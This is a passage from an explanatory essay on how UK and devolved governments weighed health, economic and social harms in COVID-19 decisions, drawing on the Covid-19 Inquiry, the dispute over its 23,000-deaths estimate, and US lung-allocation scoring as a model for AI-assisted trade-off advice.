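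The timing of a recommendation affects how people use it. Earlier research reviewed by Le and colleagues found that people who saw an AI's answer first tended to anchor on it, and that making a provisional decision beforehand made them less likely to follow bad advice. But radiologists who formed their own opinion first made less use of the AI's advice even when it was more accurate than they were. Experienced health officials might do the same, so asking them to decide first could reduce over-reliance but also lead them to ignore some good forecasts.

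## How governments were advised during COVID-19 and use AI now

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry records how ministers used advice when they decided on restrictions. It heard from Boris Johnson, the prime minister at the time, and from the officials and scientists around him. In November 2025 its chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, published *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), which reports on their decisions and compares the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Expert committees rather than AI systems advised these governments, but the committees also had to decide whether to give ministers one answer or several.

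### What ministers asked the scientists

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) is a temporary committee that the UK government assembles for each crisis. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, chaired it during the pandemic. Epidemic modellers worked in one of its subgroups and behavioural scientists in another. At first, the questions put to SAGE came mainly from the secretariat of COBR, the government's emergency committee. From May 2020 they came from a taskforce in the Cabinet Office.

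Many of the questions were hard to answer. Vallance told the inquiry that ministers' officials often wanted more detail than the evidence could support, and that requests to model very specific policies overwhelmed the modellers. The behavioural scientists, however, received some questions so vague that they had to ask for clarification, which delayed the advice. Departments also sent requests directly to the subgroups, sometimes with deadlines that one chair called almost impossible.

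The scientists often didn't know what the government was trying to achieve either. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, said his group was slow to work out the effects of a lockdown in detail because it wasn't clear that ministers would find one politically acceptable. Edmunds now thinks the group should have spent more time on lockdowns in early March 2020, before the UK locked down on 23 March.

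A frontier would have had the same gap, because it can only contain policies that somebody has simulated. If ministers rule out a policy, they should say so, and the adviser can then remove it and record why. Here the modellers had to guess which policies ministers would rule out, and they guessed wrong about the most important one.

In Wales, the government scientist Robert Hoyle asked at a first meeting what the strategy was and was told it was essentially to reduce harm, or harms. No adviser could use that instruction to choose between policies B and C, because each reduces one harm and increases another.

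### One agreed view or a menu of options

SAGE's official output was its minutes, which set out a consensus. This format goes back to a 2010 review of the swine flu pandemic, in which Deirdre Hine recommended that governments receive one unified statement of scientific advice. Whitty described the aim as a central view of the science, with the spread of opinion around it where necessary. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, said reaching agreement added two days at most. The minutes sometimes graded the scientists' confidence in a finding, and Whitty thinks they should have done so routinely from the start.

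Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling group, thought SAGE emphasised consensus too much. He argued that ministers who are given a single view see too few options and tend to pursue one course of action. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, defended the consensus approach. He argued that a prime minister given several conflicting opinions would ask which one to believe, and the decision would then rest on one person's view.

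These two arguments are compatible, because Van-Tam was talking about scientific opinions and Woolhouse was worried about policy options. It makes sense for experts to settle which of two estimates of transmission is better before they advise a prime minister, who can't judge that. Even if they agree completely about the virus, they can still present several policies, and the prime minister can judge whether to accept another month of closed schools. Hallett reached a similar position. The inquiry found that consensus had worked well on balance, but said that future minutes should state how confident the group is and what drives the uncertainty. It also suggests that advisers present a range of options, with advice on each, and leave the choice to ministers.

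Ministers would have to understand the menu of options. In private notes from 2020, Vallance recorded that Johnson struggled with doubling times and found the difference between relative and absolute risk almost impossible to grasp. (Among 10,000 people, halving a risk of death saves one life if the risk was 2 in 10,000, and 100 lives if it was 2 in 100.) Vallance didn't think Johnson was unusual, and Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary, said that many ministers lacked confidence with technical material. A table showing deaths and restricted days as numbers, not percentages, would at least avoid the confusion about risk. It wouldn't help with doubling times, which ministers need to understand to see how much infections could grow during a week's delay.

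### The missing economic forecast

SAGE did not consider how restrictions would affect the economy. The government had no equivalent body for economics and relied mainly on the Treasury. From June 2020, Johnson had an economic briefing every three or four weeks. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the inquiry that her department had modelled individual measures, such as the effect of closing schools on parents' ability to work. The Treasury never estimated how many jobs or how much output would be lost in a lockdown, or the losses from not having one.

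Lombardelli explained that nobody could reliably predict how people would behave or what the economy would have done if infections had kept rising. This real difficulty also affected the academic cost-benefit studies of COVID-19. But leaving out the comparison doesn't make advice neutral. In September 2020, ministers were considering a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to interrupt the second wave. A briefing paper for the chancellor called its economic effects catastrophic and advised pushing back strongly, but did not analyse what would happen to the economy without a circuit breaker.

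The same omission would distort the invented example with five policies. An official who saw only the figure for policy C might conclude that its restrictions cost €22 billion. Policy A has no restrictions and still loses €8 billion, so the restrictions in policy C add €14 billion. In England the government rejected the circuit breaker and then imposed a second national lockdown on 5 November. The inquiry thinks the earlier, shorter circuit breaker could have reduced the length of that lockdown or prevented it.

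By late October, Johnson was asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis". Officials had discussed an economic version of SAGE in June but never set one up, because they thought the Treasury already had the expertise. Hallett concludes that this confidence was misplaced, and the Treasury has conceded that it should have consulted outside experts more.

Lombardelli thought a model combining health and economics was unworkable. Other witnesses said it was possible, and the inquiry wants the government to develop the ability to build one. Academic versions already existed, such as the trade-off frontier that Acemoglu and colleagues drafted in June 2020. Their figures changed a lot within months, so Lombardelli was right to distrust exact figures. But ministers mostly need comparisons, and the paper's comparison between uniform and targeted restrictions held up.

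Letting officials adjust a model also creates risks. In January 2021, government departments received a simplified epidemic model meant as a teaching tool, and the Treasury modified it. Angela McLean, then chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence, had found substantial flaws in another Treasury model and wrote that she had no confidence in the department's ability to alter this one. It is fairly safe for an AI adviser to let ministers' staff change the weights given to competing outcomes, since those are theirs to choose, but letting them change the assumptions about how the disease spreads is riskier.

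The government had even less analysis of social harms. The BBC reported from the inquiry's hearings that infectious disease specialists dominated SAGE and that the government had no formal way to assess effects on mental health, education or deprivation.

### Scotland's four harms

In April 2020 the Scottish Government tried to bring these effects together by adopting a framework that listed four harms: direct harm from the virus, other harm to health, harm to society and harm to the economy. A Four Harms Group followed in October. According to Hallett, the framework became the main way of presenting economic advice to Scottish ministers. Before the framework, ministers had recognised the pandemic's economic and social effects but had not fully integrated them into decisions.

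Scotland's framework provided four dimensions for a frontier, while the UK government had one good dimension and part of another. Estimating how options performed on all four was harder. The inquiry found little evidence of substantive economic modelling in any of the four nations. Elizabeth Lloyd, chief of staff to the First Minister, also said that teams did not always seem to hear each other, and that economic teams weren't ready to explain to businesses and others why particular restrictions stayed in place. The framework has no separate dimension for liberty, so the loss of freedom counts only through its effects on health, society or income.

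Scotland avoided a nationwide lockdown in autumn 2020, but this is weak evidence for the framework. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* attributes the slower rise in cases to strict local measures that the Scottish Government introduced quickly. A government could act just as quickly with a cruder list of harms.

The other two devolved governments were less systematic. Wales set up a group of advisers on social and economic effects in July 2020, but it concentrated on the medium and long term and left the immediate effects to two economists on secondment. Its chair, Jonathan Price, said uncertainty limited how far experts could quantify the costs and benefits of a package of restrictions. In Northern Ireland, the economy minister, Diane Dodds, said ministers had no impartial counterbalance to the medical advice, although she was content with the economic expertise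 in her own department.

### What the public could read

SAGE's minutes normally stayed secret until a crisis was over. Vallance pressed for a change. The government released a first set of papers on 20 March 2020 and the minutes of every meeting so far on 29 May. By then a former chief scientific adviser, David King, had set up a rival group called Independent SAGE, largely in response to the secrecy.

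| Government | Scientific advice made public |
|---|---|
| UK | SAGE minutes from 29 May 2020, then usually within two weeks of each meeting |
| Scotland | Short summaries from the start, full minutes from 2 November 2020 |
| Wales | Nearly all advisory papers from May 2020 |
| Northern Ireland | No minutes from its own advisory group, which ministers didn't receive either |

The UK government did not publish the economic advice, so the public could read the scientific case for a restriction but not the economic case against it. Yet economic considerations strongly influenced England's reopening in the summer of 2020. Hallett says this could have given people the false impression that science alone drove the decisions. Ministers encouraged that impression by repeating that they were "following the science". The phrase implied that scientists had settled trade-offs that, according to the democratic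 argument about advisers' authority, only ministers could settle. Hallett thinks the phrase may also have contributed to the abuse some scientists received.

Publication has a drawback when people threaten advisers. Whitty wants governments to publish scientific advice by default but is more cautious about naming the scientists, because the best ones might refuse to take part. His concern is a reason to protect names, but it doesn't apply to a table of forecasts or a set of weights.

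### How the inquiry arrived at 23,000 deaths

The inquiry's best-known finding is that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave by about 23,000. The estimate comes from a model built at Imperial College London. In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) fitted the model to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and blood surveys from seven English regions, then reran it with a different lockdown date.

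| Scenario | Deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown a week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | Not given |
| Lockdown a week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

Subtracting 25,600 from 48,600 gives 23,000. If we subtract the ends of the range instead, the earlier lockdown prevents between 10,200 and 32,700 deaths.

The inquiry's executive summary left this uncertainty out and said that modelling had "established" the reduction. The Office for Statistics Regulation objected in a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that the wording overstated confidence in the result and could mislead the public. The regulator had also asked Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, about the scenario, and he confirmed that it brought both the compulsory lockdown of 23 March and the voluntary measures of 16 March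 forward by a week. The summary had described only the earlier lockdown. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate of the lives saved by introducing both sets of measures a week earlier, and it can't show how many of those lives depended on legal compulsion.

In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definite and pointed out that the main report says the earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. He added that the paper by Knock and colleagues had not made the point about voluntary measures clear, and that the inquiry's finding on timing rested on all its evidence, not on one model. These points are fair, but the difference between the two scenarios is central for a minister deciding whether to make restrictions compulsory.

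The count also stops on 1 July. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have been immune, though the government could have avoided this by tightening the rules earlier in the autumn.

The same model allows a rough comparison that the inquiry didn't make. Extending the lockdown by two weeks could have prevented 8,300 deaths by 2 December, with a range from 1,100 to 14,100. For England's roughly 56 million people, that would have meant 784 million more person-days of restrictions, or roughly 94,000 for each death avoided. Starting a week earlier, with the same end date, would have added 392 million person-days, or about 17,000 for each death avoided. If avoiding a death is worth €3 million and we ignore lost income, the earlier start is worthwhile as long as the harm from a day of restrictions is valued at less than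 about €176 per person. For the two-week extension, the limit is about €32. Someone who values that harm at €40 would therefore support starting the lockdown earlier but not extending it.

### The dispute over weighing harms

An article in UnHerd (2025) objects that, although the report acknowledges immense harm from lockdowns, Hallett never weighs this harm against the benefits. It cites cost-benefit studies that the inquiry could have used, as well as the example of Sweden, which declined to impose lockdowns and had one of the lowest excess death rates in western Europe. The studies' results conflict more than the article suggests, but its criticism of the report doesn't depend on the studies agreeing.

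Some of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's statements are relevant to the complaint, though they were not written in reply to the article. In *Module 2 Report*, the statement that accompanied publication, Hallett said that the inquiry does not advocate national lockdowns. In its summary, the inquiry rejects the criticism that the March 2020 lockdown was wrong. It argues that all four governments had clear and compelling advice to impose the lockdown, and that the loss of life without it would have been unacceptable.

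The critics have a point about the second reason. Calling a loss of life unacceptable means weighing it against whatever would have prevented it, and the inquiry doesn't say at what rate. Hallett also criticises governments for lacking the analysis they needed to balance harms, which is awkward because the inquiry's own report doesn't fully weigh them either. The inquiry has divided the subject between separate investigations, including one on the economic response and one on the impact on society. That explains why one report doesn't contain a full weighing, but it doesn't guarantee that a later one will. The final report is due by summer 2027, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*.

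However, the inquiry's main criticism of the governments applies whatever exchange rate is used between deaths and restricted days. It argues that if the governments had introduced voluntary restrictions sooner, the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. If so, acting sooner would have led to fewer deaths and fewer restricted days, and the policy they followed was dominated (worse on both measures).

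UnHerd's strongest evidence is work by the statistician Simon Wood, which found that infections in England were already falling before each of the three national lockdowns. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), a paper read to the Royal Statistical Society in April 2025, examines whether full stay-at-home orders were necessary to reverse waves of infection, with new analyses for several European countries. It also argues that official statistics tended to overplay the risk from the virus and underplay the risks from the response. If voluntary measures would have reversed the waves with no more deaths, the lockdowns were the dominated policy.

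Much of this disagreement is therefore about which policies were on the frontier in March 2020, and better evidence on transmission could in principle settle that part. But if compulsion saved lives that voluntary measures would not have saved, everyone has to weigh those lives against the use of compulsion. The 23,000 figure doesn't show whether it did, because the model changed voluntary and compulsory measures together.

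### What the government accepted

The report makes 19 formal recommendations. The UK Government (2026) responded in March that it broadly agreed with them, although several of its answers are more guarded.

| Recommendation | Response |
|---|---|
| Routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice | SAGE papers as soon as practicable, subject to the judgment of the government of the day |
| One group to set strategy and another to run operations | Two Cabinet committees as the default, with the prime minister deciding |
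| A central taskforce to commission and combine advice | Plans drafted, and key parts tested in a national exercise in autumn 2025 |
| A framework for people at risk from a disease or from the response to it | A review of existing guidance |
| Parliament normally approves emergency powers before they take effect | Case by case |
| A legal duty to assess effects on children's rights | No legislation for now |

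The answer on publication makes a specific commitment about SAGE but no comparable one about economic advice, which was the part that stayed secret. It also lists public opinion among the factors a government might consider before sharing technical advice. A minister could therefore withhold a table of options because one was unpopular.

The two proposals that matter most for trade-offs, the menu of options and better economic modelling at the Treasury, are in the text of Hallett's report but not among its 19 recommendations. The government responded only to the formal recommendations and passed the rest to its policy teams. It may still produce something like the menu, because its new pandemic strategy includes a promise to develop a set of policy options for measures in the community, informed by their direct and indirect effects on different groups. In its response, the government doesn't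 say whether ministers would see the options side by side or whether anyone would remove the dominated ones.

### A computed trade-off that became a rule

US organ allocation has gone further, in a setting where decisions can take years. After the liver study that Wang uses as an example, Dimitris Bertsimas and other researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped the US transplant network's lung committee see how different weights would affect deaths, access to transplants and travel.

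In March 2023 the network started ranking lung patients by a single score. Urgency and expected survival after the transplant each make up 25% of the maximum. Another 25% is for access, which goes mostly to children, with a small share for people who once donated an organ. Patients who are hard to match for biological reasons, such as height or blood type, can get up to 15%, and the last 10% depends on how efficiently the lungs can reach the patient.

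People therefore chose the weights after studying the trade-offs, and a formula now applies them to every donated lung. Within months, the network corrected the points for blood type because patients with type O were receiving fewer transplants than expected. A government has far less time to notice such a mistake during an epidemic, and its restrictions apply to everybody at once.

### AI in public health bodies now

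Researchers used simulations to test the AI systems for choosing restrictions described earlier, and simulations are very different from cabinet meetings. These tests don't show how public health bodies use AI day to day. Staff can use a language model to summarise evidence or draft a briefing without anyone publishing a record of it, so published studies would probably understate this use.

The UK Government's response doesn't mention AI, even where it describes work that AI could plausibly do. The planned taskforce would commission advice, combine it and keep one shared set of data for ministers. A language model could help draft precise questions for SAGE, and an optimiser could search for policies the modellers hadn't thought of. Neither could estimate lost income without an economic model, and the response doesn't include a plan for the Treasury to build one.
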